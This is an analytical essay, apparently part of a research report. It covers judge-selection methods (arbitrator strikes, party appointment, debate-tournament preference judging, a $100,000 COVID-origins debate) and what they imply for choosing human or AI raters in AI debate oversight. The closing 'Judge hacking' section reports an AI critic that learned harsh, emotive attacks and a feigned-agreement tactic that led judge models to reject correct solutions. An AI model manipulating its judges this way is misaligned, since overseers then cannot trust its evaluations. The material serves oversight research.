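Pairs of students earned only 2% to 3% more per round under shortlisting than under veto-rank, leaving aside the opposed rankings, where a pair's total is fixed. Veto-rank has real flaws, but a developer and a critic who agreed to use it would not be making a serious mistake.

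### Employers who reversed their rankings

Some evidence of gamesmanship also comes from outside the laboratory. New Jersey's Public Employment Relations Commission used veto-rank from 1985 to 1996 to choose arbitrators for disputes between public employers and unions. De Clippel and colleagues found 249 instances in which an employer had the same two arbitrators on its list in two cases, and neither arbitrator had served in either case or in any case between them. In about a third of these instances, the employer reversed its ranking of the two.

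An honest employer with fixed opinions would never reverse its ranking of two arbitrators, and one that ranked people at random would do it half the time. The reversals suggest strategy but don't prove it, because an honest employer might also change its order if the second dispute called for different expertise or if it had heard something new about one of the arbitrators.

Employers and unions also struck some of the same people, so their rankings were not exactly opposed, which is when a party can gain by misreporting its preferences. The same incentive would arise with AI raters if the parties dealt with each other often enough to predict each other's strikes. An organiser could reduce it by removing careless raters before sending out the list, which would leave fewer people both sides want to strike.

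### When one side knows the arbitrators better

De Clippel and colleagues assume that both parties know the candidates equally well. That is reasonable for unions and employers, but much less so for a customer bringing a first claim against a brokerage firm over lost savings. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) examines 4,699 disputes between customers and brokerage firms from 1998 to 2019. In these disputes, both sides strike and rank names from the same lists, which FINRA draws at random.

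Egan and colleagues first checked whether the choice of arbitrator matters. The facts of the case and the adviser's history explained 19% of the variation in awards. Adding the arbitrator's identity raised this to 55%. That increase overstates the arbitrators' influence, because shuffling the arbitrators among the cases at random still explained 37%. After allowing for noise, they estimate that an arbitrator who is one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awards 14 percentage points less of the amount claimed. On the median claim of $240,000, that is $33,600 less.

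If firms and customers were equally good at striking names from the list of proposed arbitrators, an arbitrator's leaning would not affect their chances of getting a case. Egan and colleagues had the full original lists for 536 cases. Arbitrators who usually gave below-average awards were about 50% more likely to serve than those who gave above-average awards. This result compares arbitrators listed for the same case, so differences between cases cannot easily explain it.

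Two other findings support the idea that knowledge is what matters. Before 2007, each party could strike as many names as it liked. When FINRA limited strikes to four per list, the firms' advantage fell by more than half. Customers who hired lawyers specialising in this kind of arbitration also got arbitrators whose usual awards were about 8 points higher than those of the arbitrators who heard self-represented customers. Customers with specialist lawyers may differ in other ways, but because the lists are random, much of the gap probably arose during the striking and ranking.

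The measurements show which arbitrators are more generous, but not whose awards are correct. A firm that strikes the most generous arbitrators could be removing people who award too much, but customers get no comparable chance to remove people who award too little.

The brokerage cases show that one-sided knowledge about the judges, as in the example of the fifteen raters, also matters in practice. A party would have the same advantage with human raters of AI systems if only it had their records, as a developer or its contractor often would.

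### How the hope of more work can tilt a whole pool

FINRA pays arbitrators only for the cases they decide, typically between $1,200 and $2,900 per case. An arbitrator who wants more cases has to avoid being struck from the list of candidates by the parties. If only the firms know how arbitrators have ruled, a generous award to a customer makes firms more likely to strike the arbitrator from later cases, but it doesn't make other customers more likely to keep the arbitrator, because they don't know about it.

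Egan and colleagues modeled this competition. In the model, each arbitrator has a view of what award would be fair, but can depart from it to improve the chance of being selected. If arbitrators cared only about money, each would try to be slightly friendlier to firms than the rest, until all of them were as friendly as possible. They stop short of that because they also care about fairness.

In the calibrated model, choosing arbitrators without the parties' input would raise the average award by 8% of the amount claimed, or about $60,000. About 60% of that effect comes from the firms' better choices within a given pool. The other 40% comes from the pool itself, because every candidate already leans towards the firms, which even a well-informed customer can't avoid.

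The model also predicts that two reforms meant to help customers would hurt them. Doubling arbitrators' pay would lower the average award by $45,000, because arbitrators would have more to lose if a firm struck them from the list. Giving each side more strikes would also lower awards. If customers were as well informed as firms, both changes would help them.

The evidence that the arbitrator pool as a whole favors firms is weaker than the evidence that firms are skilled at striking arbitrators. The data only show how arbitrators differ from one another, so Egan and colleagues had to infer the pool's overall bias from their model. They also assumed that customers know nothing about the arbitrators, although their own results suggest that specialist lawyers know a fair amount.

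AI raters would develop a similar tilt only if they knew a party could strike them, could guess which ratings that party wanted, and cared about getting more work. Freelance raters paid by the task probably do care about getting more work. They may already face this pressure without any strikes, because a developer that chooses its own raters can stop inviting the ones it dislikes. In that case, letting a critic strike raters too, with as much information about them as the developer has, would create some pressure in the other direction.

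### Accurate or merely balanced?

Giving both sides the same records may make arbitrators' decisions more balanced, but not necessarily more correct. Egan and colleagues cite earlier studies of disputes between unions and employers, in which both sides were well informed and the arbitrators were roughly interchangeable. But Klement and Neeman (2013), in *Does Information about Arbitrators' Win/Loss Ratios Improve Their Accuracy?*, show how arbitrators who want to seem fair can make mistakes deliberately.

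In the model, a new arbitrator may decide one case now and another later. Some arbitrators always side with employers and some always side with employees. The rest can tell who is right and prefer to rule that way, but they also want the fee for a second case. The parties receive three names, each strikes one, and the remaining person decides.

If the parties have only a general suspicion about each candidate, they strike the people most likely to be biased. Klement and Neeman proved that this produces more correct decisions than a random draw, provided that the pool includes candidates suspected of favoring each side.

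Letting the parties see past decisions can bias even fair-minded arbitrators. Suppose people suspect one of them of favouring employers. If she rules for an employer, even correctly, the suspicion grows and the next employee will probably strike her, whereas ruling for the employee removes the suspicion. If the fee for the next case is large enough, she will rule for the employee whatever the evidence.

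Making past decisions visible can greatly reduce new arbitrators' accuracy. Suppose that one in five of the newcomers suspected of favouring employers always sides with them, and that employers deserve to win half of the cases. If past decisions are secret, the fair-minded arbitrators are always right and the biased ones are right half the time, so the newcomers are right 90% of the time overall. If past decisions are visible and the fee is large, the fair-minded arbitrators always rule for the employee in their first case. They are then right only half the time, like the biased ones, so the newcomers' accuracy falls to 50%.

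The fair-minded arbitrators decide their second case correctly, and the parties can now recognise them. But Klement and Neeman proved that this does not make up for the earlier mistakes if all arbitrators start under equal suspicion and the fee is large. With a small fee, visible records do more good than harm. The model leaves out the possible benefit that a biased arbitrator, concerned about reputation, might rule more fairly to get another case.

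Strikes can backfire when all the candidates suspected of bias lean the same way, perhaps because one party chose the organisation that maintains the roster. Suppose three candidates have a 10%, 60% and 80% chance of being biased towards employers. The employee strikes the third and the employer strikes the first, which leaves the candidate with a 60% chance of bias. With a random draw, the chance would have been 50%. If the three chances are 10%, 20% and 80%, the strikes leave the candidate with a 20% chance, compared with about 37% for a random draw. So mutual strikes make a biased arbitrator less likely if most of the roster is probably fair, and more likely if most of it is probably biased.

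Disputes over internet domain names may show how one side can benefit from choosing who runs the case. A trademark owner who wants someone else's domain name chooses which approved organisation will handle the dispute. Klement and Neeman cite a 2002 study by Michael Geist, in which trademark owners won just over 83% of cases before a single arbitrator chosen by that organisation, but 60% before panels of three. On those panels, each side names one member, and the third comes from a list that both sides review. The domain-name authority and some of its arbitrators disputed the findings, and people who asked for a larger panel may have had stronger cases.

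The lesson for AI raters depends on whether the parties can see how accurate each rater has been. Klement and Neeman accept that information about arbitrators would be purely beneficial if it showed whether their past decisions had been correct. That is rarely possible in arbitration, but an organiser of AI ratings can include some questions with known answers and show both parties how each rater did on them. Where no answer is known, the parties would see only how often a rater had favoured each side.

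Raters could deliberately balance such a tally, but only if they can tell which rating each side wants. They often can't tell when comparing two unlabelled chatbot replies, but they can when judging whether a company's model is safe.

### Arbitrators whom one side appoints

In much international arbitration, each side names one member of a panel of three. This can bias the panel in two ways. A party will look for someone who already sympathises with its case (the selection effect), and an arbitrator may come to favour a party because it appointed them (the affiliation effect). It is hard to separate the two effects using past awards, because parties do not choose arbitrators at random.

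Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, isolated the effect of being appointed by a party with an experiment on professional arbitrators. The arbitrators read about an invented case and said how the parties should share its costs. Some, picked at random, read that one of the parties had appointed them, and others read that the appointment was blind. Wolters Kluwer's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators* reports that, among 266 participants, those with a party appointment were roughly 20 percentage points more likely to make the other side pay.

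Prior sympathy cannot explain this gap, because participants were randomly assigned the version they read. Rogers (2023), in *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator and the Meaning of Impartiality*, doubts that the experiment reveals much about real tribunals. She quotes the researcher Susan Franck, who points out that answering a survey for half an hour is very different from living with a case for two or three years. Arbitrators also have wide discretion over costs, so they may be more careful when deciding who wins. And the experiment tested individuals, whereas on a real panel the other side's appointee may have the opposite bias.

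Evidence from real cases comes mainly from dissents. In a study of investment disputes described by Rogers, Albert Jan van den Berg found that nearly all dissents by party-appointed arbitrators favoured the party that had appointed them. Puig counted 54 separate opinions in a similar study. About 65% favoured the appointing party, and the rest did not clearly favour either side. Rogers objects that both researchers' counts of dissents included opinions that agreed with the result.

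Even so, the absence of dissents against the appointing party is hard to explain by chance. If appointment made no difference, the winner's appointee would sometimes dissent in the loser's favour. But panels were unanimous in 78% of van den Berg's cases and about 84% of Puig's, so the loser's appointee usually accepted the result. Party-appointed arbitrators seem to favour their appointers but don't reliably vote for them.

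### The argument over party appointment

In a 2010 lecture in Miami, Jan Paulsson, a leading arbitrator, called for a change in the practice of letting each party appoint its own arbitrator. *Are unilateral appointments defensible?* (Mourre, 2010) summarises his argument that parties have no right to make such appointments, and that nobody can expect a party to accept the legitimacy of an award made by its opponent's arbitrator. Paulsson would have the parties choose every arbitrator jointly or leave the choice to a neutral body.

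Critics of letting parties appoint arbitrators can point to some remarkable cases. In the dispute over Alaska's boundary with Canada, one of the supposedly impartial American appointees was Elihu Root, the US Secretary of War at the time. In a later case under the North American free trade agreement, the American appointee said government officials had told him that losing the case could mean losing the agreement. Rogers recounts both cases, along with the defenders' reply that a few scandals don't show that a common practice is bad.

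Another objection is that letting each party name an arbitrator rewards partisanship even when neither party wants it. Both might prefer a panel of three neutral people, but a party that names a neutral arbitrator while its opponent names a partisan is at a disadvantage, so both name partisans. The arbitrator Juan Fernández-Armesto compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, the standard game theory example of two people whose self-interested choices leave both worse off.

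Defenders reply that partisanship is self-defeating, because the other panel members stop listening to an arbitrator who behaves like an advocate. They also say that partisanship loses arbitrators future work, but the evidence for this is mixed. Strezhnev found that arbitrators who dissented went on to chair fewer panels, but found no drop in how often parties appointed them.

The other main defence is that parties want the practice. Charles Brower, another prominent arbitrator, called it one of arbitration's "most attractive aspects", according to ABA (2024). Johnny Veeder at first agreed with Paulsson but later called the party-appointed arbitrator the "robust keystone" of the system. In a 2017 survey that Rogers cites, 66% of respondents thought keeping party appointments was desirable. Rogers thinks this defence is inadequate because outsiders also have to live with the result, and the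 parties' confidence matters less to them.

Some critics of letting each party appoint its own arbitrator would still allow partisan appointments if everyone is open about them. In CPR's *Shall We Have an Adult Conversation About Legitimacy?*, one such critic accepts that informed parties may agree to each appoint a best friend, though he doubts that the result should be called arbitration.

Rogers defends party appointment on different grounds, arguing that panels of polite colleagues tend to agree too quickly and that an arbitrator appointed by one side can act as a devil's advocate, making sure the others consider that side's best arguments. Some of the outnumbered AI judges who gave up correct answers in Carro and colleagues' panels might have kept them if given a reason to.

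This benefit depends on discussion, and most AI raters work alone. Without discussion, two opposed partisans mostly cancel out. Suppose each debater in the supersonic flight case appoints their keenest supporter, so that one judge has a 95% chance of voting for side A and another has a 5% chance, while the third judge has a 60% chance. If they vote independently, the panel finds for A about 59% of the time, almost as often as the third judge would alone. The organiser would be paying three people for one person's judgment, and whoever chose the third judge would have most of the control over the verdict.

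The affiliation effect is easier to avoid with people who rate AI systems than with arbitrators. An organiser can collect both parties' nominations and invite the raters without telling them who nominated them. An anonymous rater usually couldn't guess which party it was, though a well-known arbitrator with published opinions might. Hiding the nominations wouldn't reduce the selection effect, which could be stronger than in arbitration if the parties had detailed records of how each rater had scored similar answers.

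## What happened when human debaters chose their own judges?

Teams in American school and college debating have a large say in who judges them. They usually get a judge both sides like, but some coaches say the method has kept Black judges and women out of important debates. Two private contests over COVID-19 had no organiser who could impose a judge. The sides in one quickly agreed on two judges, while those in the other were still arguing about judges after a year.

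### How mutual preference judging works

Before a tournament, each team sorts all the judges into tiers. The organisers then try to give each debate a judge whom both teams put in the same tier. High schools often use six tiers, from 1 for the best judges to 6 for strikes, while college teams more often rank every judge in order.

Software does most of the matching. Tabroom's *Settings*, a guide to a program that runs debate tournaments, explains how it scores each possible judge for each debate. It multiplies the difference between the two teams' ratings by one weight and the sum of the ratings by another, and a low total is best. The guide suggests weights of 65 and 20. Suppose Northside is about to debate Westbrook and five judges are free:

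| Judge | Northside's tier | Westbrook's tier | Difference × 65 | Sum × 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evans | 2 | 2 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Brandt | 3 | 3 | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Alvarez | 1 | 2 | 65 | 60 | 125 |
| Doyle | 5 | 5 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Chen | 1 | 4 | 195 | 100 | 295 |

Evans is the best match. If Evans is busy, Brandt narrowly beats Alvarez, even though both teams prefer Alvarez to Brandt. An organiser who objects to this result can lower the first weight to 50, which reduces Alvarez's score to 110. Chen comes last, behind a judge whom both teams rated just above a strike.

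The program looks for the lowest combined score across all the debates in a round, so Northside and Westbrook may lose Evans to another pair. Suppose the other pair would score 40 with Evans and 210 with Brandt. Giving that pair Evans and sending Brandt to Northside and Westbrook makes the total 160, compared with 290 if the two judges are swapped.

Organisers also give some debates priority when they assign judges. The 2025 rules of the Tournament of Champions, a national high school event at the University of Kentucky, are typical. From the third round on, organisers first assign judges to teams with two losses, whose place in the elimination rounds is at risk (TOC, 2025). Undefeated teams are assigned judges later and so tend to get ones they like less.

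### The organisers' case for it

Jim Menick, a coach who has run many tournaments, argued for the system in *Mutual Judge Preference is a Good Thing* (Rostrum, 2013). Tournament staff used to decide who the best judges were, so the choice depended on the prejudices of one or two people. Some tournaments then averaged every team's rankings, but that favored the judges most teams liked. Under mutual preference, only the ratings from the two teams in the debate count, and Menick argues that any bias should even out because both teams gave the judge the same rating.

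Menick later published placement figures for 2,928 preliminary rounds of Lincoln-Douglas, a one-against-one format, in NDCA's *Some interesting statistics on MJP in LD* (2014). The rounds were from the Yale, Bronx, Princeton and Columbia tournaments. Both debaters had placed the judge in their top tier in 2,538 rounds (87%), in their second tier in 132 (5%), and in their third tier in about 4%. The two debaters had placed the judge in different tiers in about 3% of rounds. Menick gives the combined share for the top two tiers as 93%, though his counts come to 91%. At least half of the poor matches involved debaters who were already out of contention.

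These are good results for the debaters, but they don't show that opponents agree about who judges well. Each tier held eight to ten judges. If two debaters each picked nine favourites at random from a pool of fifty, they would have at least one in common 86% of the time. That calculation doesn't account for other debates needing the same judges, but it shows how easily a large pool can produce a mutual first choice by chance.

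Debaters with opposite tastes are harder to match with a judge. Lincoln-Douglas has a "circuit" style and a "traditional" style, and at first only the circuit teams ranked judges. If one side had no rankings, the organisers followed the other side's, so circuit debaters got their favourites even against traditional opponents, much as brokerage firms got friendlier arbitrators than customers did. Menick and his colleagues responded by making coaches label each judge they brought as circuit, traditional or newcomer, so that teams who didn't know the judges could at least sort them by style.

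Once both sides ranked the judges, each put the other's favourites near the bottom. More debates went to judges whom both sides had placed in their third or fourth tier, and once or twice a debate went to someone in both sides' fifth tier. Menick welcomed this because debaters would have to learn to persuade people who did not already share their style. But a judge in the middle of both lists is not always a moderate. Menick says such a judge may be unknown to both sides or have peculiar views.

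A larger top tier makes such matches rarer. FGCCFL's *Mutual Preference Judging* describes a four-grade scale that a Florida league began testing in 2024, which requires each team to give an A to at least half of the judges. If two teams each give an A to more than half, they will have at least one A judge in common. However, a larger top tier also makes an A a weaker sign of how much a team wants that judge.

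Some teams misreport their preferences to gain an advantage. Menick thinks this usually backfires because, as he wrote in *In which we present three things you should know* (2017), the team has to outwit every possible opponent. That seems right for tournaments where each team submits one list before it knows its opponents. The students who gamed veto-rank in de Clippel and colleagues' experiment had an easier task because they knew their opponent's preferences in each round.

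### How a low rating becomes a veto

At Menick's four tournaments, each team could strike only 8% of the judges, but it had to put another 18% in each of the fourth and fifth tiers. As Chen's score shows, one team's fourth-tier rating can be enough to keep out a judge the other team strongly prefers. Each team could therefore make about 44% of the pool unlikely to judge it, unless its opponent also rated the same people low.

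This can shut out a group of judges that many teams like. Suppose 30% of teams rate a group highly and the other 70% rate it low. If opponents meet at random, both teams rate the group highly in only 9% of debates. In 42%, one team rates it highly but the other's low rating keeps it out. In the remaining 49%, both teams rate it low. A random draw would let the group judge all three kinds of debate.

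College policy debate, in which pairs of students argue about government policy, is split between two styles. Cal State Fullerton's *Not Debatable* (2021) describes a traditional style that relies on expert evidence and a critical style, advanced by Black debaters, that also draws on music, poetry and personal stories. Traditional teams are the majority and are mostly white.

### Black judges in elimination rounds

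In *Change Gone Come* (2025), Shanara Reid-Brinkley, who helped lead Fullerton's debate programme, reviewed where Black judges were placed in the elimination rounds of national policy tournaments from 2013 to 2022. She concludes that teams arguing for a specific plan, most of them white or otherwise non-Black, leave Black judges off their preference sheets, and that this significantly limits the number of Black judges in those rounds.

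Records of who judged can show that Black judges are scarce in elimination rounds, but they cannot by themselves show which teams rated them low. Black judges are also rare in the pools at national tournaments, as Reid-Brinkley said in 2021, and a judge with ties to one of the teams has to stand aside. The fairest comparison would be with the Black judges available for each round, and the teams' preference sheets would be better evidence still. Even the judges may not know how they were chosen. In the National Debate Tournament (2013) ballots, one judge of that year's final could not tell whether both teams had wanted them there or whether they were there because of a "radical pref sheet disparity".

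Motive is even harder to infer from placement records. Reid-Brinkley said in 2021 that many predominantly white teams had pushed Black judges out "on the basis that they would be biased on racial issues". A team that did this was judging people by race. But a team might also give low ratings to everyone who favours the critical style, which would exclude many Black judges if they favour it more often. A researcher could separate the two motives by comparing one team's ratings of Black and white judges who have similar views on style. Tournaments such as the Tournament of Champions already require judges to publish those views.

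The effect on the panels would be the same either way. An American lawyer accused of a racially motivated strike has to give a reason for it, but under mutual preference a debate team doesn't have to explain its choices.

### Women on judging panels

In *You Just Have To Try* (Rostrum, 2017), the coaches Shane Stafford and Sandra Berkowitz reported that elimination panels had too few women. Their survey was rough, since they looked at three large tournaments on the same weekend and guessed each judge's gender by name. Tournament staff in policy debate told them that mutual preference was the reason, because staff were looking for three judges whom both teams had rated 1.

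The ranking system cannot be the whole explanation, because panels were also unbalanced in Public Forum, a format intended for judges from the general community, where teams usually get a few strikes and no rankings. Stafford and Berkowitz thought the staff there weren't paying attention to the issue. They found an exception in a more critical form of policy debate, where women took three of six semifinal seats and all three seats in the final. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that the teams' tastes matter as well as the ranking system.

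Stafford and Berkowitz want tournament staff to check panels before announcing them and to accept a woman whom both teams rated 2 or 3. With Tabroom's suggested weights, replacing a judge both teams rated 1 with a judge both rated 2 would add 40 points to the score, and a judge both rated 3 would add 80. They also want tournaments to spend their hiring budgets on women and people of colour, and coaches to count the women in each of their tiers. Their own team once struck the only woman available for a late round at the Tournament of Champions. When the coaches pointed this out, the students changed the strike.

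Tabroom lets organisers give extra weight to judges who identify themselves as adding diversity. The extra weight could bring in a judge whom both teams rated 2, but it would have to be very large to help a judge with a score of 380, whom one team rated 1 and the other 5. Fullerton went further and changed how its tournament placed Black judges on panels. Reid-Brinkley said many white traditional teams then stayed away because they assumed the more diverse pool would treat them unfairly. Georgetown, whose tournament had attracted mostly white teams, accepted the policy when it held a joint event with Fullerton in 2021.

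Hiring more varied judges also does little if teams can strike them. *Handling mandated judge preferences* (2015) describes a tournament in Newark whose organisers brought in judges they thought every entrant should be ready to face. It also describes a similar case in which the organisers had hired judges to make the pool more diverse, and then had to consider whether to let teams strike them.

### Two judges for a $100,000 debate

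Saar Wilf, a wealthy Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim, a project that uses probability calculations to answer disputed questions. He offered to bet $100,000 on its conclusions, including that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. Peter Miller, who thought the virus had spread naturally from animals, accepted and put up the same amount.

The blogger Scott Alexander describes the debate in *Practically-A-Book Review* (2024). Wilf and Miller advertised for judges on a forum for readers of Alexander's blog and agreed on two. Will van Treuren was a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer was an applied mathematician who had worked on mathematical virology. Each received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. Both heard three long sessions of argument and questions, then gave separate verdicts in favor of Miller.

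Rootclaim's standard terms split the stakes if the two judges disagree, so accepting a doubtful judge is less risky. Miller had estimated that a smart and unbiased judge would side with him 80% of the time. If the judges' errors were independent, he would have had a 64% chance of winning, a 32% chance of a split and a 4% chance of losing. But two judges who heard the same speeches could easily make the same mistake, so his risk of losing was probably higher.

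Rootclaim paid, but it raised its estimate of the probability that the virus came from a laboratory. In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, Wilf (2024) argued that the judges had, in effect, averaged his cautious figures with Miller's extreme ones. He had claimed that one feature of the virus was 20 times less likely to have arisen naturally, although he thought he could have argued for a far larger number. Miller estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that an outbreak from a laboratory would first appear at the Wuhan market. Taken at face value, these two figures together favour Miller by 500 to 1.

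The judges' own accounts weaken this criticism. Stansifer wrote about 30,000 words on the evidence before he attempted a calculation, and he doubted that the calculation was appropriate. Van Treuren reached the same answer by intuition and by calculation. Outside opinion also favoured Miller's position, a natural origin. A group of skilled forecasters put the odds of it at 75 to 25, although the debate was one of their sources, and the 168 scientists in a survey also favoured it overall.

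Wilf told Alexander that he respected the judges but thought they had got it wrong. He wanted future debates to be in writing, because Miller had been quick and well prepared in person, and he wanted to hear more from the judges along the way. On its website, Rootclaim attributes the verdict to its own mistakes in structuring the debate. Wilf could hardly say that his opponent had picked the judges, since he had agreed to them himself, but he still had plenty of other reasons to reject the verdict.

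### A year without judges

Wilf had also accepted a challenge from Steve Kirsch, a multimillionaire anti-vaccine campaigner who had offered to bet $500,000 on a debate about whether vaccines work. When Alexander wrote about the Miller debate in 2024, Wilf and Kirsch had been stuck on choosing judges for a year.

Alexander thinks the two contests turned out differently because of their subjects. Many intelligent people had not made up their minds about the origin of COVID-19, so a judge could be both well informed and undecided. He compares the vaccine dispute to a debate about whether the Earth is flat. Nearly every competent judge already thinks it is round, so the flat-Earth side would reject them. Anyone still undecided would be too strange for the other side to trust. Miller had made the same argument. It seems plausible, but the contests also differed in their stakes and the people involved,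 so we can't tell from them which difference mattered most.

The same problem could arise with AI systems. If a critic claims that a model is dangerous and nearly every qualified expert disagrees, requiring both sides to accept each judge may leave nobody to decide. The developer could just as easily reject every expert who has noticed the danger. Letting each side strike names from a fixed list avoids this, as long as the two sides together cannot strike everyone.

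Rootclaim also lets the two sides have a consulting company pick the judges. The company chooses without interference, and each side then removes one judge. But the sides still have to agree on the company and on the kind of judges they want. The standard terms specify what happens if the judges disagree, but not what happens if the parties never agree on any judges.

Debate tournaments cannot allow long delays. At the Tournament of Champions, teams help choose their own panels from the quarterfinals on by striking names from a list. In Lincoln-Douglas debate, the tournament staff choose three judges themselves if the strikes do not arrive in time. In policy debate, the staff toss a coin for the result if a judge takes too long to decide, which is a poor way to find the better team but gives everyone a reason to finish on time.

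Without such a default, a veto favours whichever party prefers no decision. A developer that can keep selling its medical model until a panel has judged it has a reason to object to every candidate. If the model cannot go on sale until the panel has met, the patients' group has a reason to do so instead. Alexander's account does not show that Wilf or Kirsch was stalling, and an outsider would find it hard to tell, because a party that wants delay can raise the same objections as one that distrusts the candidates.

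## Do strikes make a panel more accurate when one side is wrong?

When a question has a true answer, strikes can remove biased judges without making the panel any better at finding that answer. The debater defending the false answer gains most by striking the most capable candidates, because they are the most likely to vote against it. The other debater strikes the least capable, so the panel ends up with people of moderate ability.

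Neither debater has any reason to distinguish ability from bias when striking judges. Suppose side A is right about supersonic flight, and two candidates each have a 90% chance of voting for A. One is an engineer who follows the arguments closely. The other had already made up her mind and agrees with A. Side B has equal reason to strike both. The two candidates would be likely to vote differently only if A's answer were false, because the engineer would then probably vote against it and the other candidate would probably still vote for it.

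Side B doesn't even need to know that its own answer is false. It only has to work out which judges it would lose.

*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) lists biased judgement and limited expertise as separate bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. Strikes might reduce bias, but they don't address limited expertise.

### A pool of mixed ability

The following examples use invented numbers. Each has nine candidates, three seats and three strikes per side. The judges vote independently, the majority decides, and both sides know how likely each candidate is to vote for the true answer.

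In the first pool, the candidates' chances of being right run from 0.50 to 0.90 in steps of 0.05. The side with the false answer strikes the people at 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90. The other side strikes those at 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, which leaves the people at 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75.

If three judges have chances *a*, *b* and *c* of being right, the majority is right with probability *ab* + *ac* + *bc* − 2*abc*. Each of the first three terms includes the case where all three judges are right, so the last term subtracts the two extra counts. For the struck panel, this gives 0.455 + 0.4875 + 0.525 − 2 × 0.34125, or 78.5%.

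A random draw could produce 84 panels. Across these panels, the product of two members' chances of being right averages 0.4879, and the product of all three members' chances averages 0.3386. A random panel is therefore right 3 × 0.4879 − 2 × 0.3386 of the time, or 78.7%.

So the strikes do almost nothing to make the panel more accurate. The three ablest candidates would be right 94.1% of the time, but the side with the false answer removes those three.

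### A pool of partisans

In the second pool, three candidates always vote for the true answer, three always vote for the false one, and three are open-minded and each right 75% of the time. Each side strikes the other's partisans, so the three open-minded candidates take the seats. Their majority vote is right 84.4% of the time.

A random panel does much worse, because partisans often control it:

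| Members of the random panel | Number of panels | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three partisans of the true answer | 19 | 100% |
| One partisan of the true answer, two open-minded | 9 | 93.75% |
| Three open-minded | 1 | 84.4% |
| One partisan from each side, one open-minded | 27 | 75% |
| One partisan of the false answer, two open-minded | 9 | 56.25% |
| Two or three partisans of the false answer | 19 | 0% |

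The 84 panels average 63.8% accuracy, so strikes add more than 20 points. Klement and Neeman's proof that strikes can beat a random draw of arbitrators rests on similar assumptions, since everyone unbiased in their model can tell who is right.

The improvement depends on the open-minded people being right more than half the time. If they were right only 44% of the time, like the people in Carro and colleagues' debates who began with a false belief, strikes would lower the panel's accuracy from 46.7% to 41.0%.

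### A pool with a few experts

Strikes do the most harm when few candidates are good judges. Suppose six candidates are right 55% of the time and three experts are right 95% of the time. The side with the false answer can strike all three experts, and its opponent can only choose which of the six weaker candidates to remove.

The table compares the three pools. It includes the Quantile mechanism from Cohen and colleagues, which would rank the nine candidates by their chances of being right and seat the second, fifth and eighth.

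| Pool | Random panel | Struck panel | Quantile mechanism | Three ablest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed ability | 78.7% | 78.5% | 79.3% | 94.1% |
| Partisans | 63.8% | 84.4% | 75.0% | 100% |
| A few experts | 76.7% | 57.5% | 77.3% | 99.3% |

The 100% is misleading, because those three people would support the same answer if it were false.

A dispute over a model's political bias might draw a pool like the second, with many people committed in advance. A debate about a technical claim that few people can follow has a pool closer to the third, and such claims are the reason for using AI debate. In that case, strikes would lower the panel's accuracy by nearly 20 points, even though both sides had the same number and used them perfectly.

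### Judges who make the same mistakes

All these figures assume that judges err independently. If judges tend to make the same mistakes, adding more of them helps less. *SLMJury* (2026), which tests small language models as judges, gives a formula for this. If *K* judges are each wrong with probability *ε*, and the correlation between two judges' errors is *ρ*, the variance of the panel's average error is *ε*(1 − *ε*)[1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*]/*K*. With no correlation, the variance for three judges is a third of that for one. With a correlation of 0.7, it is four-fifths for three judges and about three-quarters for seven.

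Correlations that high are realistic for AI judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries of Qwen3 models on one benchmark, and 0.66 to 0.71 within juries of MiniMax models. Predictions that assumed independent errors missed the juries' real accuracy by a median of 7.8 points on that benchmark and 9.3 on another. Juries that mixed different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

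The same paper corrects for this by letting questions vary in difficulty, so that nearly every judge gets the easiest ones right and the hardest ones wrong. With this correction, the second pool's three open-minded judges are right 80.0% of the time if the correlation between their errors is 0.2, and 75.5% if it is 0.7. A random panel stays at about 64%, because most of its failures come from partisans. Strikes still help, but at the higher correlation they add about 12 points instead of 20.

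Strikes may also make the panelists' errors more correlated, because the people left on the panel lean the same way, possibly for the same reasons. In the first pool, a correlation of just 0.2 among the struck panel's members would lower its accuracy to about 75%, which is worse than a random panel would do if its errors remained independent.

Striking the strongest judge does less harm when the judges share the same mistakes. *SLMJury* compared all ten three-judge juries that could be drawn from its five best judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%, because the top models mostly failed on the same questions. A debater that struck the strongest of these models would gain very little, since the next one would make nearly the same mistakes.

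### Judge hacking

Assuming a fixed error rate also understates the problem, because AI debaters can learn which mistakes a judge makes. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI system honest. One requirement is that the human judges have little systematic error, meaning error that follows a pattern. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) explains in its summary of the sketch that random errors should average out during training.

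If judges get a random 30% of debates wrong, honest debaters still win 70% of the time, so training rewards honesty. But suppose judges are usually right, yet nearly always believe a claim that comes with a moving story. Debaters will then learn to tell such a story every time, a problem called judge hacking, and the judges' accuracy on other claims won't prevent it.

AI critics have already persuaded AI judges to reject correct answers. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update*, trained one AI to solve competition mathematics problems and another to criticise the solutions, while a weaker model judged whether each solution was valid. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language. In a longer version of the debate, it first agreed that the solution appeared correct, then denounced it in its final turn. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions,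 and a stronger judge did the same, but more slowly.

The solutions kept improving even though the judge was rejecting good ones. Wells and colleagues suggest that the solver still gained by giving its best answer, because better answers were more likely to be accepted. A panel that is often wrong might therefore still be useful for training, as long as better answers win more often than worse ones. But it would be useless for deciding whether a particular model is safe.

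In these experiments, the critic had to try to persuade whichever judge the researchers supplied. With strikes, it could also have removed any judge that ignored its tone.

### Whether strikes would leave a diverse jury

Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 paper by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. It shows how judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and argues that diverse juries might reduce the risk. A trick has to work on most of the judges at once if their weaknesses differ, but a weakness they all share lets one trick defeat a panel of any size.

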